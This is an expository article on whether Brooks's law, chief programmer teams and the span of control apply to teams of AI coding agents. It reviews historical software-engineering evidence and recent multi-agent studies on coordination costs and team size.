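# Brooks's law, chief programmer teams and span of control applied to teams of AI agents

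## The three theories and the teams they are applied to

Brooks's law, the chief programmer team and the span of control are three ideas, from software engineering and management theory, about why a leader cannot get more done simply by adding workers. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, worked out an arithmetic for the span of control in 1933. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the chief programmer team in 1971. Frederick Brooks stated his law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." All three men wrote about people, but one person can now set many AI agents to work on the same project, and software developers in particular have gone back to Brooks to ask whether the old limits still apply. The answer depends on what kind of worker an agent is and on which of the three limits is meant, since they are easy to confuse.

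### Agents and the person who directs them

An agent is a running instance of an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. When the model produces a command to open a file or run a test, other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then produces its next step from the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. An agent may go through the loop a hundred times for a single request.

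An instance is one running copy of the model. Training sets the numbers inside the model, which then stay fixed while any number of instances run from them at the same time. Two instances of one model differ only in the text each has been given or has produced. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the person's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and the agent's own earlier steps. Large windows hold about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At roughly ten tokens per line, a program of 100,000 lines would fill such a window and leave no room for work, so an agent on a big project works from a selection of the code. When the window fills up, the surrounding software commonly replaces the older text with a summary, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless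 it goes back to the source.

This is also why a new instance starts without memory of the project. A programmer who has spent a year on a system remembers the decisions made during that year. An agent holds what it learns about a project in its context window, and loses it when the session ends. The next instance has the model's general knowledge from training, plus whatever text somebody supplies. Developers reduce the problem by keeping notes in the project for each new instance to read, but the notes take up part of the context window and somebody has to keep them correct.

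Wes McKinney, a software developer, asked in an essay whether Brooks's lessons apply to agents. He describes a virtual team with "no persistent memory and no shared understanding of the system they are building." He is an example of a director, the one person who sets the work of a team of agents and answers for the result. He runs several sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in parallel. To keep the agents from overwriting one another's files, he uses git worktrees, which are separate working copies of one project. He reports that he now writes basically no code and uses more than 10 billion tokens a month. He has also built a tool, roborev, to supervise the sessions and check their output.

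In McKinney's arrangement, the person opens each session and gives each agent its task. Alternatively, the person can direct an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. The person then writes one request and reads one combined result, while the orchestrator writes the workers' instructions. Each worker typically starts with only what the orchestrator passes on, so if the orchestrator omits a requirement, the agent that needs it may never receive it. Orchestrators can also direct other orchestrators, which lets a group grow well past the number of sessions a person could open by hand.

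### Brooks, Mills and Graicunas

Frederick Brooks (1931–2022) joined IBM in 1956, helped to design its Stretch computer, and in 1964 became manager of OS/360, the operating system for the company's System/360 mainframes. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, counting clerks, writers and machine operators, and Brooks guessed that it took 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. It came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. Brooks left IBM in 1965 for the University of North Carolina. He called his book, published ten years later, a belated answer to Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, who had asked him why programming was so hard to manage. He introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously."

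Harlan Mills (1919–1996), of IBM's Federal Systems Division, proposed the chief programmer team in a company report of June 1971. As Brooks describes the problem, a few excellent programmers will produce a coherent system but take far too long over a large one, while a large group has enough people to build it but divides the design among too many of them. Mills proposed adding people without adding designers. One person, the chief programmer, specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program, and the other members of the team support that person. Brooks compared the arrangement to a surgical team, in which one person does the cutting, and called the chief programmer the surgeon. The evidence for the method in 1975 was thin. Mills's colleague F. T. Baker had described one trial in an article that IBM later included in its *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study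 Report* (1973). The trial took 132 man-months and Baker thought it a success, but he left open whether the method would work on larger projects, and OS/360 was some 450 times larger.

Graicunas studied how many people should report to one manager. Vytautas Andrius Graičiūnas (his Lithuanian name) grew up in Chicago, moved to Lithuania in 1927 and worked as a consultant across Europe, according to Gaidis (2015), in *Vytautas Andrius Graičiūnas*. Armies had long kept the number of officers reporting to one commander small, but business had no settled rule. Graicunas quoted a story about the president of General Electric, who thought his eight or nine direct reports were too many and was reorganising to bring the number down to four or five. Nobody had a good theoretical reason for choosing four or five, and there was constant pressure to have more people report directly to the top man, since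 access to him brought status and the chance of promotion.

Graicunas offered a reason for limiting the span of control in a paper of March 1933, which he wrote with some help from the British management writer Lyndall Urwick. Most people have read the version that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. The paper limits a superior to five direct subordinates, "and most probably, only four", except where the work is routine. Accounts of Graicunas's death differ. According to Gaidis, the Soviet secret police arrested him in Kaunas in 1951, and he died in a Siberian camp in January 1952. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, relies on an earlier biographical note, according to which he was arrested in Moscow after a visit to the American embassy in 1947 and died in prison after a hunger strike.

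### Three limits in three places

Brooks argued that when the parts of a job have to fit together, workers must spend time keeping them consistent. He reckoned that this effort grows as n(n-1)/2 when every pair of n workers has to coordinate. Training new workers takes more time. Past some point, an extra worker uses up more hours than they contribute, and the schedule gets longer.

The chief programmer team limits how many people make the design. This protects what Brooks called conceptual integrity, the quality of a system that reflects one consistent set of ideas. His own worst decision on OS/360 shows how a lack of it differs from a shortage of hours. The architecture manager said his ten good men could write the external specifications properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 men and promised to do it on time. Brooks gave the job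 to the 150, partly because they would otherwise have sat idle. The work took ten months anyway, the specifications were much worse, and he estimated that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

Graicunas based his limit on how much the leader can keep in mind. In his example, a superior called Tom has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them singly and with the two together, but whenever he arranges work for them to do in his absence, he must also keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. Graicunas called these last two cross relationships. Counting each pair once, n subordinates have n(n-1)/2 of them, which is Brooks's expression, so five subordinates form ten pairs. In Brooks's account these pairs take up the workers' time, whereas in Graicunas's they take up the superior's attention. Graicunas's total also includes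 the superior's dealings with every possible group of subordinates.

The distinction matters because a team can avoid one limit and still exceed another. Brooks suggested building large systems with surgical teams of ten, so that only 20 people, the surgeons, would have to coordinate a project of 200. That cuts the number of possible pairs, his own measure of communication effort, from 19,900 to 190. But 20 surgeons reporting to one person would be four times the maximum Graicunas allowed. Brooks put a system architect above the surgeons to design the whole system from the top down. To keep that job manageable, the architect must leave the implementation alone.

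Suppose a director gives twenty agents twenty unrelated faults to repair in one program. This is close to what Brooks called a partitionable task, one that workers can share without communicating, such as reaping wheat or picking cotton. Graicunas also relaxed his limit for subordinates whose work is unconnected, since they create few cross relationships. Neither Brooks's law nor Graicunas's limit should therefore restrict the team much. The design can still suffer, because the agents may repair the program in twenty different styles, and the director still has twenty results to judge. If the director uses an orchestrator instead, only one agent reports to the director, and Graicunas's count for the director falls to a single relationship. The orchestrator must then keep track of the parts in its context window, and the agents below it settle points of design that the director may never read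 about.

McKinney's experience also mixes the limits. He writes that different sessions may produce contradictory plans, which humans then have to reconcile. Two human colleagues could settle this between themselves, but with agents it falls to the director, so the coordination work Brooks described adds to the supervisory load that Graicunas studied. McKinney also complains about design. As two of his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with bloated code from earlier sessions, and he expects this to get worse as the code grows. This is one developer's account of his own projects, with no comparison to a human team, and he allows that the difficulties may look quaint in two years.

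The three theories rest on premises about people, and it is not obvious in advance which of them carry over to agents. Brooks assumed that a newcomer must learn the project from an experienced colleague, who stops working to teach, and that coordination takes up working time. Every new agent instance also has to learn the project, but it can read a long document in moments, and no colleague has to stop working. The case for the chief programmer depends partly on differences in talent (Brooks cited a study in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst) and partly on the chief's direct control of the code. Instances of one model have the same training, however, and a director in McKinney's position no longer writes code. Graicunas assumed that a superior can attend to about six things at once, which should also be true of a human director.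 He also assumed that subordinates' opinions of one another affect the work, and it is much less clear what the equivalent would be between two agents that have never exchanged a message. The question for anyone leading agents is which of these premises still hold, and whether the others are enough to support a limit when one fails.

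## Brooks's law: why adding people to a late project delays it

Brooks's law grew out of his criticism of how managers estimate programming jobs. They measure a job in man-months, a man-month being the work one person does in a month, and Brooks called the unit "a dangerous and deceptive myth". The cost of a job is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, because everyone draws a salary every month, but progress is not. A manager who estimates twelve man-months and assigns three people for four months has assumed, usually without noticing, that six people could finish in two months and twelve people in one.

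Whether that assumption is safe depends on the task. Brooks distinguished four kinds by what happens to the finishing time as workers join:

- A perfectly partitionable task, such as reaping wheat, takes half the time with twice as many workers.
- In an unpartitionable task, each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra workers make no difference. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it. He thought many software tasks were like this, because programmers have to do so much debugging in sequence.
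- Some tasks divide into parts that need communication. More workers still shorten the job, but by less than an even trade of people for months.
- In a task with complex interrelationships, the time falls at first. Then the communication outgrows the saving, and each further worker makes the job longer.

Brooks's law applies only to the fourth kind of project. Brooks put software construction in that group because the parts of a large program depend on one another in so many ways, a judgment he based on his experience of large systems rather than on measurements. In the other kinds of project, heavy staffing may waste money but should not delay completion.

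### Training and intercommunication

Brooks divided the burden of communication into intercommunication and the training of each new worker. Every worker has to learn the technology, the project's goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Nobody can learn these things for someone else, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. Documents do not remove this effort. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) recalled perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, none of them successful. Each time the new team in effect started over, although it had good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some of the people from the old team. These are one man's recollections, and he blamed the break-up of a close-knit team rather than poor training, but they suggest that much of what a team knows is never written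 down.

Intercommunication grows faster because it follows the number of pairs of workers, n(n-1)/2. Three workers need three times as much pairwise coordination as two, and four need six times as much. A team of ten has 45 pairs. Brooks added that the burden is greater still if groups of three or four have to meet to settle things.

Brooks also explained why teams tend to learn late in a project that they are behind schedule. A large program consists of many tasks, some of them chained end to end, and the chance that every one goes to plan is tiny. His rule was to allot a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to component testing and early system testing, and a quarter to testing the system with all its components. Few of the conventional schedules he examined allowed half the time for testing, though most of the projects ended up spending half their time on it.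 Many were on schedule until system testing began. Teams therefore often learn they are late when little time remains and much of the remaining work must be done in sequence, which is the worst time to add people.

### Brooks's worked example

Suppose a manager estimates a task at 12 man-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milestone. The manager assumes that only the first part of the task was underestimated, so nine man-months of work remain, with two months left. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

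The newcomers need training, however able they are, and one of the three experienced people has to provide it. If this takes a month, the project spends three man-months (two on learning and one on teaching) that were not in the original estimate. Meanwhile the other two experienced people do two man-months of work, which would leave seven. But more than seven remain, because the team must now split the task five ways instead of three, which loses some finished work and lengthens system testing. At the end of the third month, five trained people have one month to do substantially more than seven man-months of work. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

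The training time Brooks counted is not enough to produce his result. Without any help, the original three people would finish their nine man-months of work in three months, at the end of month five. Five trained people would finish seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, a little before the middle of month five. For the two plans to tie, redividing the task and doing the extra testing would have to take another three man-months, and Brooks gave no estimate for either.

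The gap widens if the manager decides that the whole estimate was too low by half. Then 18 man-months remain, and finishing on time takes nine people, so the manager adds six. Brooks left this calculation to the reader, but he had no doubt that the larger team would deliver a poorer product, later, than the original three would on a new schedule. Even if all three experienced people stopped work for a month to teach, the nine could then do the 18 man-months in two months and finish at the end of month five. The original three working alone would finish at the end of month eight. To lose that lead, the larger team would have to waste 27 man-months on dividing the work again, testing and coordinating, which is more than twice the original estimate for the entire job. That could happen on a project where everybody must constantly consult everybody else, but Brooks's claim is much stronger than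 the observation that newcomers need training.

Brooks accepted that, on paper, adding enough people could rescue the schedule. If training were the only extra work, a manager who added four people instead of two in the first case would finish in four months. He objected that this turns a team of three into a team of seven, which needs a different organisation and a different division of the work. He preferred to set a new schedule with plenty of room, or to cut the task down openly. He worried most that a manager who added two people and saw the project still behind a month later would be tempted to add more, with each round bringing another month of teaching and another division of the work.

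### A simple model of team size

A small formula makes it easier to see how the costs interact. It is an illustration and not Brooks's own. Let W be the work in worker-days, n the number of workers, t the days each worker spends on training, and c the worker-days that each pair spends on coordination over the whole project. The pairs together cost c × n(n-1)/2 worker-days. If the n workers share this cost equally, each of them loses c(n-1)/2 days, so

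schedule = W/n + t + c(n-1)/2.

Adding one worker to a team of n reduces each person's share of the work by about W/n² days and adds c/2 days of coordination per person. The schedule is shortest when these are equal, at n = √(2W/c). With 100 worker-days of work and half a worker-day of coordination per pair, that is a team of 20. The table does not include training.

| Workers | Days of work each | Days of coordination each | Schedule in days | Worker-days paid for |
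|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 105 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 122.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 195 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 | 490 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 19.75 | 21 | 1,680 |

Ten people and forty people finish on the same day, but forty use four times as many worker-days. Completion time also changes little with team size near its minimum. A manager who chooses the fastest team size, twenty people, uses 195 worker-days, whereas fifteen people would use 152.5 and finish in about 10.2 days, less than half a day later.

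The best team size is inversely proportional to the square root of c, the coordination per pair, so c has to fall to a quarter before the best team size doubles. But c depends partly on design. On OS/360 every programmer was supposed to see all the material, and each had a copy of a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages. David Parnas, a computer scientist, argued for the opposite approach, information hiding, in which programmers divide a system into modules with well-defined interfaces and keep the inside of each module to themselves. In 1975 Brooks dismissed this as a "recipe for disaster", but by 1995 he had written that Parnas was right and he was wrong. If a programmer needs to know only the interfaces of a few neighbouring modules, most of the n(n-1)/2 pairs have little to discuss. That count is then an upper limit on the pairs that need to coordinate, and the actual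 number depends on how well the system is divided.

In the formula, training adds t days to the schedule whatever the size of the team, so it doesn't affect the best number of workers. A team of forty that trains together before the work starts loses no more calendar time than a team of five. Training does harm when people join late, because the people teaching them would otherwise be finishing the job.

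The size of that harm is easy to calculate if we ignore coordination and the new division of the work. Suppose the present team needs L more days to finish. The manager adds k newcomers, who contribute nothing for t days while d members of the present team stop work to teach them. The project loses d × t worker-days to teaching. By the time the old team would have finished, the newcomers have contributed k × (L-t) worker-days. The gain exceeds the loss if L is greater than t(1 + d/k). In Brooks's example, where one person spends a month teaching two newcomers, this threshold is a month and a half. The team had three months of work left, so the training alone did not make the product late, though it would have with only a month left. The threshold is a minimum, since a new division of the work and extra coordination both raise it.

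### Simulations of late hiring

A company cannot run the same project twice to see whether late hiring hurt it, so several researchers have simulated projects instead. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick of MIT used system dynamics, which simulates how quantities such as staff numbers, experience and remaining work affect one another over time. For their book *Software Project Dynamics* (1991), they took a model of a middle-sized project, added a learning curve for new staff and the extra work of training and communication, and varied how many people joined and when. Adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it finish later. Newcomers set the project back at first, and the loss took weeks to make up, so adding people early was much safer than adding them late.

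In a separate simulation, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* examined how fast people leave, how fast a company replaces them and how fast the replacements learn the job. These rates could raise both the cost and the duration of a project by as much as 40 to 60 per cent. Ramp-up therefore makes a project substantially slower and more expensive even when the manager is only replacing people who leave.

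In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) used the same kind of simulation and varied how strictly the tasks had to be done in sequence. Extra people again always raised the cost, but they delayed the project only when the tasks were under a certain degree of sequential constraint. Hsia and colleagues also found that each project has a date, T, and that the effect of extra staff depends on whether a manager adds enough people before it. The condition on L above gives a rough idea of why such a date should exist. As the remaining work shrinks, a day comes after which newcomers can no longer make up the time spent teaching them.

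R. D. Stutzke built a simpler model in 1994 and checked it against a real project, which had slipped midway and then met its original schedule after the manager doubled the staff. This one case shows that the law doesn't always hold, but not how often adding people works. Stutzke counted the time that experienced people spend mentoring, but left out the added communication in a larger team because he thought it a second-order effect. Most people take the opposite view from Brooks, that the growing number of pairs of people who must communicate causes most of the delay.

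Brooks reviewed this research for the 1995 edition of his book and called Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's treatment the best. But he objected that neither they nor Stutzke had accounted for the effort of dividing the work again, which he had often found far from trivial. His own example depends on that effort. The simulations show that training and mentoring do not always delay a project, but they do not settle whether dividing the work again would.

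### Records of real projects

The most substantial data Brooks cited came from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which covered 63 projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the schedule with the lowest cost, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months. A job of 1,000 man-months should take about 25 months with an average of 40 people. Projects that planned for less time than this became sharply more expensive, and hardly any succeeded in under three quarters of it, or about 19 months for the same job, however many people they had. In Brooks's own example, a manager planned four months for a job of 12 man-months. The formula gives 5.7 months, and three quarters of that is 4.3, so the plan was too short from the start.

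Boehm's floor limits how much extra people can shorten a schedule, which supports Brooks's complaint about the man-month. It does not establish Brooks's law, because extra people could still do the schedule no harm. Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, argues that people too often jump from the trivial observation that 36 people cannot do in one month what three can do in a year to the claim that newcomers always set a late project back more than they help it.

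The software estimation company QSM examined the projects in its database that had large teams. They did not take notably longer than average. Heavy staffing even had some benefit on small projects, but the advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also produced more defects, and they cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million lines. Managers had not necessarily added people to these projects late, so the data are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about Brooks's law. Still, the pattern resembles the right-hand side of the table above near its lowest point, where the cost climbs steeply while the schedule barely changes.

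More recent researchers have studied the public history of open source projects. Some found that output per developer falls as teams grow, and others found that it rises. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) attributed much of this conflict to poor data. Of the more than 125 million repositories in a 2019 snapshot of GitHub, only about 1.8 million were original projects with more than one developer and a reasonable history. The rest included copies and personal file stores. Most of the remaining projects were small, so Gote and colleagues sampled 201 projects evenly across ten bands of team size, from two to four people up to more than 870. They measured output per developer in eight ways, such as the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) and the number of lines changed. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and they traced the fall to changes in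 how the developers collaborated. They also showed that careless handling of the same kind of data could make output per developer falsely appear to rise with team size.

Psychologists call a fall in output per person as a group grows the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, who described it in 1913. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a paper on whether such findings are stable, summarises Gote and colleagues as concluding that both the Ringelmann effect and Brooks's law apply to collaborative software development. The data support only the first conclusion. In the table above, each developer produces over a third less per day in a team of 20 than in a team of ten, yet the larger team finishes two and a half days sooner. Brooks's law requires the team's total output to fall, at least for long enough to miss the date, and a fall in output per developer does not show that. Productivity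 also seems to depend on how the work is divided. One of the studies reviewed in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) found higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally, a pattern that resembles Brooks's surgical team.

### The objection from open source

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case against Brooks in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He named "Linus's law" after Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond argued that Brooks had assumed that everybody on a project talks to everybody else. Most open source developers work on separate subtasks and interact very little. They send their changes and bug reports to a small core group, and only its members bear the full burden of coordination. In the model above, n(n-1)/2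 applies only to the core group.

Schweik and English (2007), in *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*, tested the two laws on projects from SourceForge, then probably the largest host of open source software. They classified 107,747 projects by their release history. Successful projects had at least three releases over six months or more and at least a few users. Abandoned ones had typically gone a year without a release. Three people checked a random sample of 300 projects by hand and found an error rate of 6.4 per cent. Schweik and English then compared the 15,782 successful projects with the 30,592 that their developers had abandoned after a first release. Each additional developer multiplied the odds of success by 1.24. About a quarter of projects with one developer succeeded, against 58 per cent of those with six and 74 per cent of those with eleven. *Brooks' versus Linus' Law*, a later version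 by Schweik, English and two others, also reports that the odds of success rose with the number of developers.

Schweik and English concluded that the data favoured Linus's law over Brooks's. They acknowledged that developers may join projects that are already doing well, and that a single snapshot cannot separate this effect from the benefit of extra developers. They suspected that both happen. The measure of success is another weakness, because a project counts as successful if it stays alive and has some users, however long its releases take, and most volunteer projects have no deadline. A volunteer project with one developer may die when that developer loses interest, so extra people can keep a project alive as well as add labour. More than 80 per cent of the successful projects had five developers or fewer, a range in which even a pessimistic model predicts that another worker will help.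 The study is good evidence that small projects benefit from more people, but it has little bearing on whether a late project with a fixed deadline does.

### Where the law still holds

After reading the simulations, Brooks still called his law "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth" and meant it as a warning to managers who would otherwise hire without thinking. The evidence is stronger for cost than for delay. In the simulations, extra people always made a late project more expensive, and the large teams in QSM's data cost several times the average. Extra people delay a late project further only if it is so close to its end that newcomers cannot make up for the time spent training them, if much of the remaining work must happen in sequence, or if the team loses a great deal by dividing the work again. Nobody in these studies measured the loss from dividing work again on real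 projects, although Brooks's example depends on it.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, cites a British study of runaway projects, defined as more than 30 per cent over schedule or budget, in which about half the managers had tried to recover by adding staff. He thinks some of them may have been right to do so. He argues that the law applies to the final phase of a project, and that managers of chaotic projects are poor judges of whether they have reached it. When such a manager believes the project is three weeks from the end, it may be six months away, which gives new people time to become useful. The project will still finish later than planned, but McConnell would attribute that to the original estimate.

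## Whether adding agents costs what adding people costs

McConnell thought a manager could sensibly add people to a late project if enough time remained for them to become useful. A programmer may need a month for that, but an agent can read the project's notes and start work within minutes, so by this test a late project could nearly always use more agents. But besides training, Brooks counted the effort of keeping the parts consistent and dividing the job again among more workers, and the work that has to happen in sequence. Researchers have now put teams of agents on shared jobs, and some of these obstacles have shrunk much more than others.

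### Learning the project

In Brooks's example, three people had two months to finish nine man-months of work, and the manager added two more people. Training took three man-months, and the team missed the date. Suppose instead that the two newcomers are agents that need no training, each as productive as one of the original three. In two months the five supply ten man-months, which leaves one man-month, or about four working days per member, for dividing the work again and for extra testing and coordination. The manager can therefore still miss the date, but it is much harder for the larger team to finish later than the original three would have. The original three needed three months, in which five workers supply 15 man-months, so the larger team would have to waste six man-months to finish no sooner. If the newcomers needed training, wasting three man-months on top of it would be enough.

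The condition for late hiring, L > t(1 + d/k), leads to the same conclusion. With no teachers, the time remaining only has to exceed the training time, which for an agent is minutes or perhaps hours. If training were the only drawback, it would almost never be too late to add an agent.

However, agents repeat their ramp-up, because each new instance starts without memory of the project. If orientation takes a tenth of every session, ten agents do the work of nine for as long as the project lasts. A person who trains for one month and then works for nine also spends a tenth of their time on ramp-up, but that share shrinks the longer they stay. An agent's share does not shrink over time, and it may grow because a larger project gives each new instance more to read.

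In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes using 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler. The job took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line program that could compile the Linux kernel for three processor families. Every session began with no context, and Carlini found that the agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects. He told them to keep extensive notes on the project and its current state, and assigned one agent to documentation. The average session cost about $10 and used a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens. The input includes everything the agents read, so orientation accounts for only some unknown part of it.

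If all 16 agents ran without a break, a session lasted under three hours. In effect, Carlini replaced his entire team several times a day, and the project continued. When Brooks saw projects move between laboratories, they had to start over after a single change of team, despite good documentation. Agents may therefore be better than people at continuing from written material alone.

The agents also had a lot of help from Carlini, who writes that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback that let them make progress without him. He kept test output to a few lines because long output fills the context window. He also added an option to run a small sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them. So Carlini did the teaching that Brooks's experienced programmers did for newcomers, but each improvement he made served every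 later session.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps of a job must wait for others, whether people or agents do the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit this places on speed. If workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n workers finish at most 1/((1-p) + p/n) times as fast as one. When p is a half, even an unlimited number of workers can only double the speed. The formula leaves out the time spent on coordination, so a real team should do worse.

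Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents obey this limit. They gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and code to render an image. Each job had 20 subtasks with their own tests, and came in three versions. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another; in the mixed version, 10 formed a chain; and in the serial version, 16 were interdependent. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In their first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance to minimize coordination.

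For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 3.6 in the parallel version, 1.7 in the mixed version and 1.2 in the serial one. The teams' speed-ups followed the same order, with clear gains on parallel work and hardly any on serial work. On parallel work they still fell short of the limit overall, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On serial work, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast. That trade would not be worth making with salaried engineers, but a director in a hurry might accept it if the tokens are cheap enough.

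Splitting up sequential work can also make the result worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Most of the teams had three workers:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave out the work and checked what came back.
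- In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals.
- In a hybrid team, there was an orchestrator, but the workers could also talk to one another.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for 260 combinations in all. They kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget constant. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change when a team did the tasks instead.

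| Benchmark tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | -35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | -11% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | -2.1% (hybrid) | -14.9% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | -19.2% (centralised) |
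| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | -39.1% (hybrid) | -70.0% (independent) |

The first and last rows show how much the effect of adding agents depends on the task. A question about a company's finances divides easily. One agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. An orchestrator split the same job into three assignments, which were to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall. Only the last was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up budget they needed for reasoning.

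Brooks assumed that extra workers bring extra hours, and asked whether the project finishes sooner. Kim and colleagues instead gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so that each member had less, and measured whether the answer was right. Some of the loss on Minecraft may therefore come from the smaller budget per agent, and a team might lose less if each additional agent came with a full budget. Their results are good evidence that a team is a bad use of a fixed budget on sequential work, but they provide little evidence about speed.

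They also found that teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This would matter a lot for software, since most of the models passed that mark on the repair tasks. The 45 per cent rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the repair or command-line tasks, but each score came from only 20 tasks and was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

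The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than that success rate suggests. In their model, the term for extra agents helping less when the single agent is strong was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after they accounted for all the data coming from just six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The simpler finding that a single agent's score helps to predict a team's score held up. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

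The main results come from models that their makers have since replaced, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models, but only on the web research tasks. Using a team raised GPT-5.2's score only from 45 to 48 per cent, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48. So teams still helped newer models, at least on a task with a lot to search and room for improvement.

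### What coordination costs agents

In the schedule model, the best team size is √(2W/c), where W is the work and c is the coordination that each pair needs. People coordinate in meetings and conversations, while agents exchange text, which uses tokens and space in the context window. Suppose this makes c a hundred times smaller, reducing it from 0.5 worker-days per pair over the project to 0.005. For a job of 100 worker-days, the best team grows only tenfold, from 20 to 200, and the schedule falls from 9.75 days to about one. Total labour stays at about 200 worker-days, because at the best team size coordination takes about as much labour as the work itself.

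Even the tenfold rise happens only if coordination takes less time relative to the work. If agents write code and exchange messages a hundred times as fast as people, W and c fall by the same factor and the best team size is still 20. The project finishes a hundred times sooner, but a twenty-first agent helps no more than a twenty-first person would. Fast messaging therefore doesn't exempt agents from Brooks's arithmetic, because the speed of their other work matters just as much.

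Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest that, by this standard, agents take considerable work to coordinate. They counted turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. All of them succeeded on 45 to 48 per cent of tasks, so the centralised team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent for about the same success rate. These success rates are averages over every kind of task, and they hide large gains on finance and large losses on Minecraft.

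Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns, which grew roughly as team size to the power 1.7. That is not far from Brooks's count of pairs, which grows almost as the square of team size once a team is large. But they fitted the curve to averages from teams of no more than four, so its prediction of 157 turns for ten agents, almost 22 times what a single agent needs, is an extrapolation. They tested teams of up to nine, though only with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents. Both models are now old, and the experiment shows only that a best size existed under a fixed budget, not what it would be for a current model with a larger budget.

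Agents benefit from exchanging messages. The independent teams, which never communicated, took 11.4 turns but succeeded on only 37 per cent of tasks, against 46.6 per cent for a single agent. The other teams had an orchestrator or a round of debate, which gave them a chance to catch mistakes before the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' token use. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as one.

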